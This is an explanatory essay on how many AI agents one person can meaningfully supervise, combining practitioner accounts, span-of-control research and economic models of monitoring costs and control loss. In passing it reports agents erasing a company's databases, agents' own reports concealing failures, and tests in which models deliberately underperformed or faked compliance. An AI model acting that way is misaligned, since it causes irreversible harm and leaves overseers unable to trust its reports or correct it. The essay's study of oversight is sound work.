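# How many autonomous AI agents one person can meaningfully supervise

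## What supervising an AI agent means and what is being counted

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. It may search a customer database, write and test a program, or draft a price quote. Firms now give these agents to ordinary employees, often several at a time, and the agents work faster than people can read. How many agents one person can supervise and still catch the serious mistakes depends heavily on what counts as supervision and what counts as one agent, and people who quote a ratio often define neither. Much of the evidence comes from management scholars and designers of remotely piloted vehicles, who asked similar questions long before language models existed.

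In *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge*, Gölles (2026) describes a small working example from his own presales work, the preparation before a customer signs anything. At the end of July 2026 he made a folder for this work, added a file of rules and used it to run Claude Code, an agent that Anthropic sells mainly for programming. Three months later he had nine such folders, each with its own agent. The agents prepare his meetings, judge which sales opportunities are worth pursuing, draft quotes, monitor existing customers and write content. None may talk to a customer, and nothing goes out without passing through him.

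How much Gölles supervises depends on how many quotes the agents draft in a day, how closely he reads them, and whether he would recognise a wrong price, so nobody could work it out from the figure nine alone.

### Agents and their supervisors

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, define an agent much as above and exclude AI that only auto-completes code. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent in more detail as a configured system S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies instructions, memory, tools, credentials and approval steps. E is the environment that the system's actions affect, such as a code repository or a payment system, and U is the person or institution that delegates authority to the system.

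Gölles's agents differ from one another mostly in H. Each has its own folder with a role, permissions and an inbox, but the same product runs in all of them. If he merged three folders into one, his count would drop from nine to seven with no change in the work.

Zhu and Cai also distinguish the delegator from the operator, who approves, monitors or takes over on the delegator's behalf. Gölles fills both roles. In a larger firm, different people fill them. For example, the board decides that agents will handle refunds, and a clerk several levels down has the stop button. Zhu and Cai consider it a mistake to treat having a takeover button as proof of effective control.

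Supervising an AI agent means setting its task and limits, approving proposed actions, following the work as it runs, inspecting the result, stepping in when something goes wrong, and afterwards finding out why. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work and found at least four forms of oversight: configuring the agent before giving it a task, planning with it, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and the researchers sought out heavy users, so supervision may look different in other occupations. Still, some of the work comes before the agent has done anything, so an employer who counts only approvals and reviews will underestimate the hours.

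### Before, during or after the action

A supervisor can approve each step in advance, watch with the power to stop the agent, or check results later. If the supervisor steps away, an agent that needs approval has to wait, an agent that was being watched keeps running with nobody to stop it, and an agent whose results are checked later carries on as usual.

An agent that needs approval in advance stops and waits for it. This prevents harm from unapproved actions but causes delays and interruptions. People who receive such requests all day tend to stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue.

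If supervisors only watch, the work continues unless they step in, even when they are away. This protects only against errors they notice in time. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a simple aid to watching. Groth, who develops Mac apps, had a coloured mark put in the title of every work thread: green for a change ready for his decision, yellow for a question, and red for a stuck agent. He could check a whole column of threads at a glance, but such marks show only the problems that an agent has already detected.

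How often a supervisor needs to check on an agent is a separate question from how capable the agent is. Zhu and Cai make this point about the time horizon, a common measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that an AI system completes with 50% success. Supervisors can't infer from a long horizon how long an agent can safely run unattended, because half the attempts at tasks of that length fail and the test tasks are cleaner than most real work.

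In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) checks his agents' work after they finish it. Five times a day, a computer in his home setup starts Claude Code on eight of his code repositories. The agents sort reported issues, repair failing automatic checks and build features he requested the night before. They then open pull requests, which are proposed changes kept separate from the main code until someone merges them. Holloran does the reviewing and merging.

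His position depends on which action is meant. He checks after all the small steps that went into a change, and before the merge that puts it into use. Gölles is in the same position with his quotes. Checking late is fairly safe as long as the work can be held back like this before it takes effect. Once an agent can send money or delete live data, a late check becomes an investigation of the damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the database erasures by an agent from the software company Replit as an example of an error that nobody could simply reverse.

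### When supervision is meaningful

Supervision is meaningful when the person can notice a serious error in time, understand it, and stop or correct it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. The difficulties they collect suggest four tests of meaningful supervision.

A supervisor needs the right information. An agent produces far more reasoning text, plans, tool calls and messages to other agents than anyone will read, and Mitchell and colleagues add that its own reports can conceal failures. Zhu and Cai therefore call a result "verifiable" only if someone can check it with evidence other than the model's own account.

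The person also needs the time and skill to judge that information. Developers short of time take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and Mitchell and colleagues cite the same research as showing that some trusted an agent to follow its stated plan. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the tests miss a fault or the agent departs from its plan. Even experts can lack the skill, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

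The person must then be able to act before the harm occurs, and must have the authority and a reason to do so. The need for a reason is easy to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user both wants the job done and provides the oversight that may delay it. Some laws now require parts of this. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that overseers of high-risk systems can interpret, override and interrupt them, but such a rule does not establish that a person can do so at each decision.

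A person can be present and still fail to supervise. Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission before every command. One command will delete a folder, but the screen doesn't show what the folder contains. Requests arrive every forty seconds, in a programming language the developer hardly knows, and the developer clicks yes. The developer has full authority and opportunity to prevent the harm, but lacks the information, time and skill to do so.

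Suppose an accountant with twenty years of experience spends each morning reading a complete and accurate list of the payments an agent made to suppliers overnight. She spots a payment to the wrong account, but the money left at 2 a.m. She needs another department's signature to suspend the agent, and her bonus depends on how many invoices clear. She has the information, time and skill to supervise the agent. Both employers could truthfully report that they keep a human in the loop, even though this accountant lacks the authority, the incentive and the chance to act in time.

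A person who passes these tests today may not pass them in a year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents erodes the attention and expertise that oversight requires, though theirs is a position paper and much of the research behind it concerns older automation and chatbots. A hint of the same effect appears in *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of developers who run several coding agents side by side. The researchers interviewed 14 developers, built a tool around the supervisory practices they found, and tested it with 16 participants. With the tool, people completed more tickets, ran more agents at once and spent less effort tracking them, but the researchers found no corresponding gain in users' control. Some participants knew that an agent needed them but not how to steer it, and some felt less familiar with the code once the tool had taken over the tracking. A null result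 from 16 people is weak evidence, but the number of agents a person can keep running is clearly different from the number they control.

### Four counts behind one ratio

Span of control, an old management term, is the number of subordinates, human or AI, that one supervisor directly oversees. The human-agent ratio is the number of agents per person in a team or firm, whether or not anyone checks their work. In this ratio, "agents" can mean at least four different things.

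The number of agents deployed per person is the easiest count to obtain and the least stable. Arimura runs six named agents for several products and a nonprofit, including an executive assistant, a developer and a marketer (*My agent setup*, 2026). All six can start subagents, and the one that manages the server can create new agents, so the number working at busy times could be much higher than six.

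That second number, agents running at once, affects the person's day more directly. Groth quotes a post by someone who has up to ten agents running on most days and estimates that they switch context a hundred times more than they did five years ago. Groth dealt with this problem himself by setting up an orchestrator for each project, an agent that assigns work to other agents and is his main point of contact. This reduced his span of control to a handful of orchestrators, however many agents ran beneath them.

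Agent-hours per human hour is the ratio of the time agents work to the time people work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Anthropic researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), reports that interactive agent-hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August 2026. The ratio rises when agents work overnight with nobody there to supervise them.

The last measure is the number of decisions that reach a person per hour, counting every request to approve something, answer a question or accept a piece of work. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an Anthropic employee's description of this load.

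These counts can differ widely for the same team. Suppose four people look after 2,000 customer accounts and their firm sets up one agent for each account. During office hours, 200 agents are active at any moment, and outside office hours none are. Each case takes an agent half an hour, so the agents finish 400 cases an hour. They pass one case in twenty to a person for a decision.

| What one counts | Calculation | Per person |
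|---|---|---|
| Agents deployed | 2,000 ÷ 4 | 500 |
| Agents running at once | 200 ÷ 4 | 50 |
| Agent-hours per human hour | 200 ÷ 4 | 50 |
| Decisions per hour | (400 ÷ 20) ÷ 4 | 5 |

A manager could correctly report 5, 50 or 500, depending on whether the figure counts decisions per human hour, agents running at once or agents deployed. If the agents kept up the same pace day and night while the people worked eight hours, there would be 150 agent-hours and 15 decisions per human hour, but still 50 agents running and 500 deployed.

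Each person's agents finish 100 cases an hour and pass on five for a decision. That leaves twelve minutes for each decision, but the other 95 cases go out unread. Suppose one case in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and the agents' choice of cases to pass on is unrelated to where the mistakes are. Then a person will see about one mistake in twenty. If the firm instead required a person to approve every case, each person would face 100 decisions an hour, with 36 seconds for each, and the first three rows of the table would not change. A low number of decisions may therefore reflect good filtering, or it may mean that hardly anyone is checking.

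### Microsoft's human-agent ratio

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), which drew on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, popularized the phrase "human-agent ratio." Microsoft presents the ratio as a new metric for firms and asks how many agents a role or task needs and how many people it takes to guide them. A graphic in the report shows that too few agents per person leaves capacity idle, while too many leaves people unable to apply their judgment and exposes the business to risk.

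Microsoft says the right balance of people and agents depends on the task, but it gives no number, formula or rule for what counts as one agent. Its survey asked people whether they were familiar with agents, whether they trusted AI with important work and whether they expected to manage agents within five years. It didn't measure how many agents anyone oversees, how much of the output people read or how many errors they catch. A higher ratio of agents to reviewers wouldn't show this either, since a firm could double the ratio by dismissing half of its reviewers.

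Shah (2026), in *Human-Agent Ratio*, tries to supply the missing formula. Shah works for Augment Code, which sells software for managing coding agents, and the inputs are illustrative. The method starts from the hours a team can spare for review and divides them by the hours that each agent consumes:

agents = (team hours × share allowed for oversight − hours spent reviewing human work) ÷ (changes per agent × review hours per change + administrative hours per agent)

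In Shah's example, eight engineers on a product team have 320 hours a week and may spend a quarter of them, 80 hours, on oversight. Reviewing one another's code takes 40 of those 80 hours. Each agent submits eight changes a week, each taking 1.25 hours to review, and needs another two hours for permissions, logs and similar tasks, for a total of 12 hours. Dividing the remaining 40 hours by 12 gives 3.3, so the team can sustain three agents. A platform team of six, which reviews small, reversible changes in 15 minutes each and may spend half its time on oversight, can sustain 14 agents.

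The platform team has about six times as many agents per engineer as the product team and about sixteen times as many reviews per engineer (47 a week, compared with 3).

Shah's version improves on a simple count of agents because it ties the number to a person's working hours. But it takes the length of a review as given. If the product team's engineers cut each review from 75 minutes to 30, the number of agents the formula allows them rises from three to six, whether or not they still find the mistakes.

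## How many people a manager can supervise

Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that the average person works best managing three to six others. He wanted groups of three near the top of an army and six near the bottom, because he thought a group could be larger when each member had less responsibility. At about the same time, the president of General Electric told a dinner companion that eight or nine people reported to him. He thought this was too many and was reorganising to reduce the number to four or five.

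In *Relationship in Organization*, Graicunas (1937) quoted both men and tried to give their rule a theoretical basis. He was a management consultant in Paris and had first published the paper in 1933. The management writer Lyndall Urwick helped him formulate it, according to Nickols (2011) in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*.

### Graicunas's formula

Managers usually judge their load by counting their subordinates, which Graicunas thought left out most of the load. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone and with both as a pair, and Dick behaves differently when Harry is in the room. When Tom gives them joint work to do in his absence, he must also consider what they think of each other.

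For n subordinates, Graicunas counted:

- n direct single relationships, one with each subordinate
- n(n − 1) cross relationships between subordinates, with Dick's view of Harry and Harry's view of Dick counting separately
- n(2^(n−1) − 1) direct group relationships, because each subordinate can meet the manager in the company of any selection of the other n − 1, and there are 2^(n−1) − 1 such selections

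Together these come to n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

| Subordinates | Single | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Adding a fifth subordinate raises the total number of relationships from 44 to 100, a 127% increase. Graicunas compared this with the gain in working capacity, which he put at 20%, although adding one person to a team of four increases it by 25%. He concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four, unless the work is routine.

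Graicunas's limit of four comes from an assumption rather than from his formula. He assumed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are the numbers the formula gives for a team of four. If he had assumed 56 and 1,016, his limit would have been eight. He also supported the limit by noting that most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing them once, but remembering digits for a few seconds has little in common with supervising people for a year.

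The totals are also smaller if each pair and each group counts only once. Four subordinates then give 21 relationships, five give 41 and eight give 283. Graicunas preferred the larger figures because he saw no way to give the different kinds of relationship comparable weights. But without weights the total can't measure workload, since a pair of subordinates who meet once a year adds as much to it as a pair who argue every day. *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972), a review written at the US Army War College, makes a similar criticism, that Graicunas ignored how often the relationships arise and how serious they are. A manager with twelve subordinates and a 40-hour week would have less than six seconds a week for each of the 24,708 relationships. Many managers do have twelve subordinates, so nearly all of these relationships must need no attention.

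Graicunas accepted that a manager can control more people when their work doesn't affect one another's. His example was a British infantry division in the First World War, whose general had six direct subordinates. Three of them commanded brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. Urwick later included this condition in his own rule, which Rogers quotes, limiting a manager to five subordinates, or at most six, "whose work interlocks". Supervisors also have much less need to watch people when they have reliable output figures. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control*, a 1974 journal article, also exempts the lowest level of supervision, where workers repeat one operation and their managers control them through individual output figures.

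### Simon's objection

In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Herbert Simon (1946) criticised rules of this kind by comparing them to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. One principle recommends that few people report to each manager, and another, equally plausible, recommends that a matter pass through few levels before someone acts on it. These conflict because, in an organisation of a given size, having fewer people report to each manager requires more levels.

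Simon illustrated this with two proposals for a small health department. In one, the health officer has eleven people reporting to him and spends too much time on details, so the department should appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse between him and the staff. In the other, those two posts already exist. They delay decisions and keep well-trained people from inspecting and nursing, so the department should abolish them and let nine people report directly to the health officer. Each proposal is sensible by itself, and the principle of a narrow span doesn't help choose between them.

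*Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) illustrates the effect of a manager's span with an imaginary organisation of 600 front-line workers. If each supervisor oversees up to four people, the organisation needs 202 supervisors in five layers. Raising the limit to five reduces this to 150 supervisors in four layers. Each layer also adds delay and can distort the information passing through it, effects that economists later modelled in detail.

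Advocates of narrow spans had proposed three, five and even eleven subordinates, and Simon complained that none of them had explained how they chose their number. Graicunas did publish his reasoning, but it depends on an assumed limit to how many relationships a supervisor can watch, so Simon's complaint still holds.

### The spans that organisations use

Working managers often ignored the rules. The American Management Association surveyed 141 companies in 1951, and Rogers writes that the median president had eight or nine executives reporting to him. In 55 of the 100 companies with more than 5,000 employees, the president had nine or more, and one president had 24.

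Observed spans partly reflect managers' habits, so a firm that copies another firm's ratio may be copying the habits of that firm's managers. Sears, Roebuck wanted its store managers to delegate and have many people report to them directly, but some kept adding intermediate supervisors. Rogers recounts that the company moved these managers to stores with wide spans and sent managers who liked to delegate to stores with narrow ones. The delegators then removed the intermediate supervisors at their new stores, while the other managers added them at theirs.

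The kind of work makes a larger difference. Joan Woodward studied British factories in the 1950s, covering more than 200 firms according to Meier and Bohte, or 100 according to Pocketbook's short online biography, *Joan Woodward*. Meier and Bohte report that chief executives had a median of six direct subordinates and as many as twelve, while first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50 and some had 90. Within each type of production, successful firms tended to have similar spans of control.

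In *Technology and Span of Control*, Collins and Hull (1986) describe a widely replicated curved relationship between technology and span of control, in which spans do not simply widen as technology advances. They used data from 95 manufacturing firms in New Jersey to explain the curve, starting from the idea that it is a by-product of how much tasks vary in each type of production. On this view, a foreman can oversee 50 people on an assembly line because they all do much the same thing every day.

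Meier and Bohte tested several such factors together, using data from 678 Texas school districts over four years. Schools suit this kind of study because they do the same job and produce comparable test scores. The districts averaged 13.8 teachers per school administrator, with a range from 3 to about 30. Districts with a wider mix of roles, such as teachers, aides and support staff, had fewer teachers per administrator, as did districts with higher teacher turnover. Larger districts and those with more experienced teachers had more teachers per administrator. The number of separate campuses had no statistically significant effect, although older theory held that distance makes supervision harder.

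The same districts had 2.4 school administrators for each central-office administrator. At that level the effect of teachers' experience was reversed, and more experience was associated with a narrower span. Anyone who quotes an organisation's span therefore has to say which level it refers to. Both figures are simple ratios of staff numbers, so they resemble a human-agent ratio more than a record of who oversees whom.

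Districts with wider spans had slightly better test scores, even after Meier and Bohte allowed for pupils' backgrounds, class size, and teachers' pay and experience. Each extra teacher per administrator was associated with an average score about a tenth of a point higher. The wider spans may not have caused the better scores, because districts with good teachers can manage with fewer administrators, and pay and experience are only rough measures of how good a teacher is.

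### Wider spans since the 1980s

The number of people reporting directly to the chief executive of a large firm has grown well past Graicunas's limit. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) examined job descriptions and reporting lines at more than 300 large US firms and found more managers reporting directly to the chief executive, with fewer levels in between. *How Many Direct Reports?* (Neilson and Wulf, 2012) found that the average chief executive in about 300 Fortune 500 companies had 4.7 direct reports in 1986–1990 and 9.8 in 2004–2008. Most of the increase came from heads of functions such as marketing or information technology, as *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (Guadalupe, Li and Wulf, 2012) also found.

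A chief executive may want many direct reports to learn about the company, which has little to do with checking their work. Sara Mathew took over Dun & Bradstreet in 2010 with sixteen direct reports and later cut the number to seven. She told Neilson and Wulf that she had often been drawn into issues that two of her subordinates could have settled themselves. Neilson and Wulf found that chief executives tend to have the most direct reports in their first year and fewer afterwards. They advise leaders who spend much of their time on collaboration across the company to have fewer direct reports, which is close to Urwick's condition about interlocking work.

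The average has also risen among ordinary managers, but most teams are still small. Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup surveys in which the average US manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025, while the median stayed at five to six. A few very large teams pulled the average up. Harter thinks this probably reflects firms cutting middle managers and reassigning their staff to the remaining managers.

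Harter mentions AI only as a source of uncertainty about future team sizes, not as a cause of this change. Neilson and Wulf attribute the earlier increase in chief executives' direct reports partly to technology, which let executives reach more people directly. Neither finding shows that managers with AI tools supervise more people equally well.

Coaching is among the first things managers drop when they have twelve people instead of six, according to Fortune (2026). Harter's data suggest that coaching matters. About seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged (Gallup's term for committed to their work), compared with one in four of the rest. Team size made little difference to either figure. Engaged employees may also be more likely to call a conversation meaningful, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.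 Harter says 15 to 30 minutes a week for each person is enough. For twelve people that is three to six hours, and the median manager already spends 40% of the week on their own tasks.

Bain & Company and McKinsey, which both sell advice on this subject, offer rules of thumb that follow the same pattern. Bain recommends six to eight direct reports for managers of skilled staff such as engineers, and 15 or more in call centres and on shop floors. McKinsey's *How to identify the right ‘spans of control’ for your organization* gives a figure of three to five where people learn the work through a long apprenticeship.

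These studies measured spans, test scores or engagement, and a manager can do well on all of these while reading very little of what the staff produce. None of the studies counted how many serious errors a manager caught.

### From human staff to AI agents

A manager of AI agents doesn't have to do some of the work that limits the size of human teams. Agents have no careers to plan and need no encouragement, so the manager saves the three to six hours a week that feedback takes for a team of twelve. Some teaching remains, because somebody has to write each agent's instructions and set its permissions. But a firm can give one good set of instructions to fifty agents, whereas it has to train fifty apprentices one at a time.

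Copying an agent also produces similar subordinates, and in the studies of human managers, similar work went with wide spans. Fifty copies of an agent that sorts refund requests are like the assembly-line workers in Woodward's study, where supervisors averaged 50 workers each. Gölles's nine presales agents do different jobs, so they are more like the mixed staffs that went with narrower spans in Texas. Urwick's condition also applies to agents, because two agents that change the same program can undo each other's work.

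The Texas finding on turnover is more worrying when applied to AI agents. A school district loses perhaps a tenth of its teachers in a year, but a firm that switches its agents to a new model replaces all of them on the same day. The supervisor may have spent months learning where the old model tended to go wrong, and some of that knowledge is now out of date.

Agents that run on the same model can also share its flaws. Suppose each of ten clerks independently has a 2% chance of misreading a new refund rule. The chance that at least one misreads it is about 18%, but the chance that all ten do is practically zero, and a colleague may well spot the mistake. If ten copies of an agent share whatever would cause the misreading, there is a 2% chance that all ten get the rule wrong. The expected number of wrong cases is the same, but the copies' mistakes happen all at once, and no copy is likely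 to catch another's. Real agents fall between these two cases, since they see different cases and don't always respond alike.

Because the copies share flaws, a supervisor who reads one copy's work closely learns something about the other nine, which is much less true of clerks. This saves time only if the flaw appears in the cases the supervisor reads and the supervisor recognises it.

Agents' speed is a clearer reason for a narrower span. Suppose a supervisor spends half an hour a week reviewing one employee's work. If an agent did the same job seven times as fast, reviewing the same share of its work would take three and a half hours, as much as for seven employees. The supervisor would also have less time to step in when something goes wrong. A clerk with the wrong bank details might make a few bad payments in a morning, while an agent could make hundreds.

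Managers leave most of their staff's work unread partly because employees have their own reasons to be careful, such as a bonus, a reputation or a job they want to keep. An agent has none of these to lose. The firm can withdraw its permissions, rewrite its instructions or replace the model, but somebody has to find the error first. Subordinates may also pursue aims of their own. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled tests in which models deliberately underperformed or faked compliance. An agent without a hidden agenda can still do damage if its designers gave it an incomplete objective.

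Employees also correct their managers. An experienced accountant who receives an odd instruction will ask about it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because it is trained to follow instructions and tends to try to please. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. If this zone is wide and one agent passes work on to another, a slightly wrong instruction can pass through several agents before anyone questions it. Supervisors then have to catch their own mistakes as well as the agents'.

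### How Google DeepMind's researchers treat span

Tomašev and colleagues discuss span of control directly but give no number. They write that human oversight requires establishing how many agents an expert can reliably oversee "without excessive fatigue, and with an acceptably low error rate". The answer depends on the goal, the domain, how capable and reliable the agents and their overseers are, and how much the firm is willing to pay. Critical work may justify close, expensive oversight, while routine work can be overseen more cheaply and coarsely.

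The work they cite on span of control concerns human organisations, so their discussion frames the question but doesn't test an answer. It still improves on the older rules, because one can measure fatigue and missed errors, unlike Graicunas's relationships.

Two other properties in Tomašev and colleagues' framework affect how many agents one person can supervise. One is how easily someone can verify a result. A computer can check a formal proof, so a person may be able to delegate many proofs at once, but open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or a lot of expert reading. The other is whether anyone can undo an action, and they want stricter limits on an agent when nobody can.

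The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how many missed mistakes are acceptable. Suppose each agent produces 50 items a day, and one item in a hundred contains a serious mistake. A supervisor with five agents reads 250 items a day, containing 2.5 mistakes on average. If she misses 5% of them, one mistake gets through every eight working days. With twenty agents, she has 1,000 items and ten mistakes a day. If she reads faster, gets tired and misses 20%, two mistakes get through each day. Twenty agents may be fine if the items are draft emails that a colleague will read again before sending, but even five may be too many if the items are payments.

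## Economic models of supervision and the size of firms

If an accountant reads every payment an agent makes, her hours are part of the agent's cost, even if the firm's budget lists them elsewhere. Economists have studied such costs since 1937, when Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if a business could in principle buy each hour of typing or bookkeeping from whoever sold it most cheaply that day. He answered that using a market has its own costs. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) includes learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance among these transaction costs. An employer avoids some of them by hiring a person who agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

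Directing people is costly too, and Coase used this to explain why firms stop growing. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, restates the rule that a firm reaches its limit when organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as using the market. He admits that the idea began as a tautology, and it predicts nothing until somebody works out which costs are high and when. He answered that markets work badly when the future is uncertain and one side has invested in something of little use to anyone else, because the other side can then demand better terms.

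### The costs an agent leaves behind

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) illustrated the problem of monitoring with two men lifting heavy cargo onto a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard either man lifted, so each has a reason to lift a little less. The team can appoint someone to watch, but then someone has to make sure the watcher does the job. As a solution, they proposed that the watcher keep whatever money is left after everyone else is paid.

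Software can log each step an agent takes, and an agent doesn't slack off to avoid effort. The supervisor's incentives are still a problem, as when an accountant's bonus depends on how many invoices clear. Alchian and Demsetz's reasoning suggests that she, or whoever sets her bonus, should bear some of the cost of missed errors.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) divided the cost of delegation into three parts: the delegator's spending on monitoring, any spending by the worker to guarantee good behaviour (bonding), and the damage that remains despite both (the residual loss). A sensible firm therefore tolerates some errors and stops adding supervision when another hour of it would cost more than the damage it would prevent.

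An AI agent can cut the cost of doing the work while raising the cost of supervising it. Suppose a firm handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month, with these invented costs for each invoice:

| Cost per invoice | Clerk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $5.00 | $0.20 |
| Specifying the work | $0.10 | $0.60 |
| Checking it | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| Correcting the mistakes found | $0.20 | $0.60 |
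| Damage from mistakes missed | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| Total | $5.80 | $4.00 |

The agent does the work for 96% less, but the total cost per invoice falls by only 31%. Even if the agent were free to run, each invoice would still cost $3.80. Half of the total cost with the agent is for three minutes of checking by an accountant who costs $40 an hour.

Specifying the work takes a lot of effort because people can't list every case in advance. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between people not fully stating what they want and the agent misreading what they did state. They compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, so an agent needs to learn one trade-off. A buyer may care about schools, commuting, layout and a dozen other things, and small errors about each can add up to the wrong house.

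With these figures the firm would run the agent itself. This option suits high-volume work that someone in the firm can judge quickly. With only 100 invoices a month, the same $600 spent on specifying the work would come to $6 an invoice, and the firm would do better to keep the clerk. It should also keep the clerk if the accountant needs ten minutes to check each invoice, because checking alone would then cost $6.67 an invoice.

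The firm could also buy the result from an outside supplier, which can spread the cost of specifying the work over many customers. The supplier might charge $3.50 an invoice and promise to pay for any mistake, a form of bonding that an agent with no money can't offer. Buying works best when the firm can judge the result on delivery. It is riskier when the supplier learns the firm's odd cases and the firm's staff forget them, because the supplier can then raise its price. Somebody at the supplier also has to supervise the agents, and that person may have too many of them.

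### Control lost between layers

A firm that has more agents than one person can direct may add a layer, as the app developer Groth did with his orchestrators. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967), each added layer loses some of the leader's intention. Control, written α, is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every handover, an organisation with n levels keeps

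A = α^(n−1)

If each handover keeps 90% of the intention, 81% remains after two handovers and about 73% after three. Three handovers connect four levels, such as a person, an orchestrator, an agent and a subagent.

Williamson based the idea partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people retold a passage or redrew a picture from the previous person's version. After eighteen people, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Bartlett's remark that participants could be well satisfied with their efforts. Williamson therefore expected control loss even among subordinates who fully share their superiors' aims.

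The loss limits the size of a firm because wages grow faster than useful output. In Williamson's model, adding a layer multiplies the wage bill by roughly the span of control, s, but multiplies output by only α × s. With a span of five and α at 90%, each new layer multiplies wages by about 5 and output by 4.5. A firm that keeps adding layers at these rates will eventually lose money.

Control loss can be used to quantify Simon's objection that narrow spans require more levels. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, a hundred workers need three levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has five. If each handover preserves 90% of the leader's intention, 81% remains in the first arrangement and 73% in the second. Managers with five subordinates can give each of them more attention, but this would have to raise α from 90% to above 93% to make up for the extra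 level.

The 90% figure is only an illustration, and AI agents could do better or worse. An orchestrator can forward an instruction word for word, which people rarely do. But van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn divide passing a message into formulating, transmitting, receiving and remembering it, and an exact copy mainly prevents errors in transmission. The next agent can still misread the copy, and an orchestrator that splits a job into parts has to formulate a new instruction for each.

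Williamson also assumed that nobody later repairs what is lost in handovers. A leader who compares the finished work with her original intention might find and fix two thirds of the 27% lost over three handovers, which would raise the total kept to 91%. The formula leaves out the time she would spend checking.

Economists have disputed whether control loss limits the size of firms at all. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued that it does so only if employees know when someone is monitoring them. If the checks are unpredictable, employees have to behave well all the time, and the hierarchy can grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Even if the result holds for people, it depends on deterrence, and fear of a surprise check does not prevent honest misunderstandings. Unannounced checks on an AI agent are useful mainly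 because they find errors.

### Help time and checking time

In Williamson's model, instructions lose accuracy as they pass down the hierarchy. Luis Garicano's 2000 model describes workers who learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to a manager who knows more. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) summarises the best structure in Garicano's model as the one that balances the cost of acquiring knowledge against the cost of communicating problems upward.

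Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and passes up a share q of them, and the manager spends h hours helping with each. One worker then takes up h × q of the manager's hour, so

span = 1/(h × q)

If the manager needs six minutes per problem (h = 0.1) and workers pass one problem in five to the manager (q = 0.2), each worker uses 0.02 of an hour of the manager's time, so the manager can supervise 50 workers.

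More capable agents should widen the span because they pass fewer problems up to the manager. If q falls to 0.05, the span rises to 200. But the problems that still reach the manager are likely to be harder. If q halves to 0.1 while each problem takes twice as long, the span stays at 50. Banerjee and Singh cite a model by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which the span can widen or narrow as generative AI improves, depending on whether the firm uses AI to assist or replace people, and whether those people are workers or experts.

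Workers in Garicano's model know when they are stuck, but an AI agent may not. Silent failures, which are errors that the agent doesn't report and that nobody sees without checking, don't count towards q. If an agent stops reporting half of its problems, q falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the formula doubles the span to 100, even though supervision has become harder.

The formula can be extended to cover this, though the extension is not Garicano's and is only arithmetic, with no data behind it. Suppose the supervisor also spends c hours checking each unit of work, because she can't tell in advance which ones contain a silent failure. Then

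span = 1/(hq + c)

If checking takes three minutes per unit (c = 0.05), each worker uses 0.07 hours of the supervisor's time, and the span falls from 50 to about 14. Help time is six minutes per problem throughout the table.

| Share of problems passed up | No checking | 36 seconds per unit | 3 minutes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 33 | 14 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 5% | 200 | 67 | 18 |
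| 0% | no limit | 100 | 20 |

If each unit takes three minutes to check, the span can't exceed 20, even with an agent that never needs help. Starting from a span of 14, the firm would gain more by cutting the checking time to 36 seconds, which raises the span to 33, than by buying such an agent. This assumes that the supervisor still finds the errors in 36 seconds.

If she doesn't separately check the problems she helped to solve, the span is 17 instead of 14, but the ceiling is still 20. She could also check only a sample, which lowers the average checking time but leaves the errors in the unchecked units.

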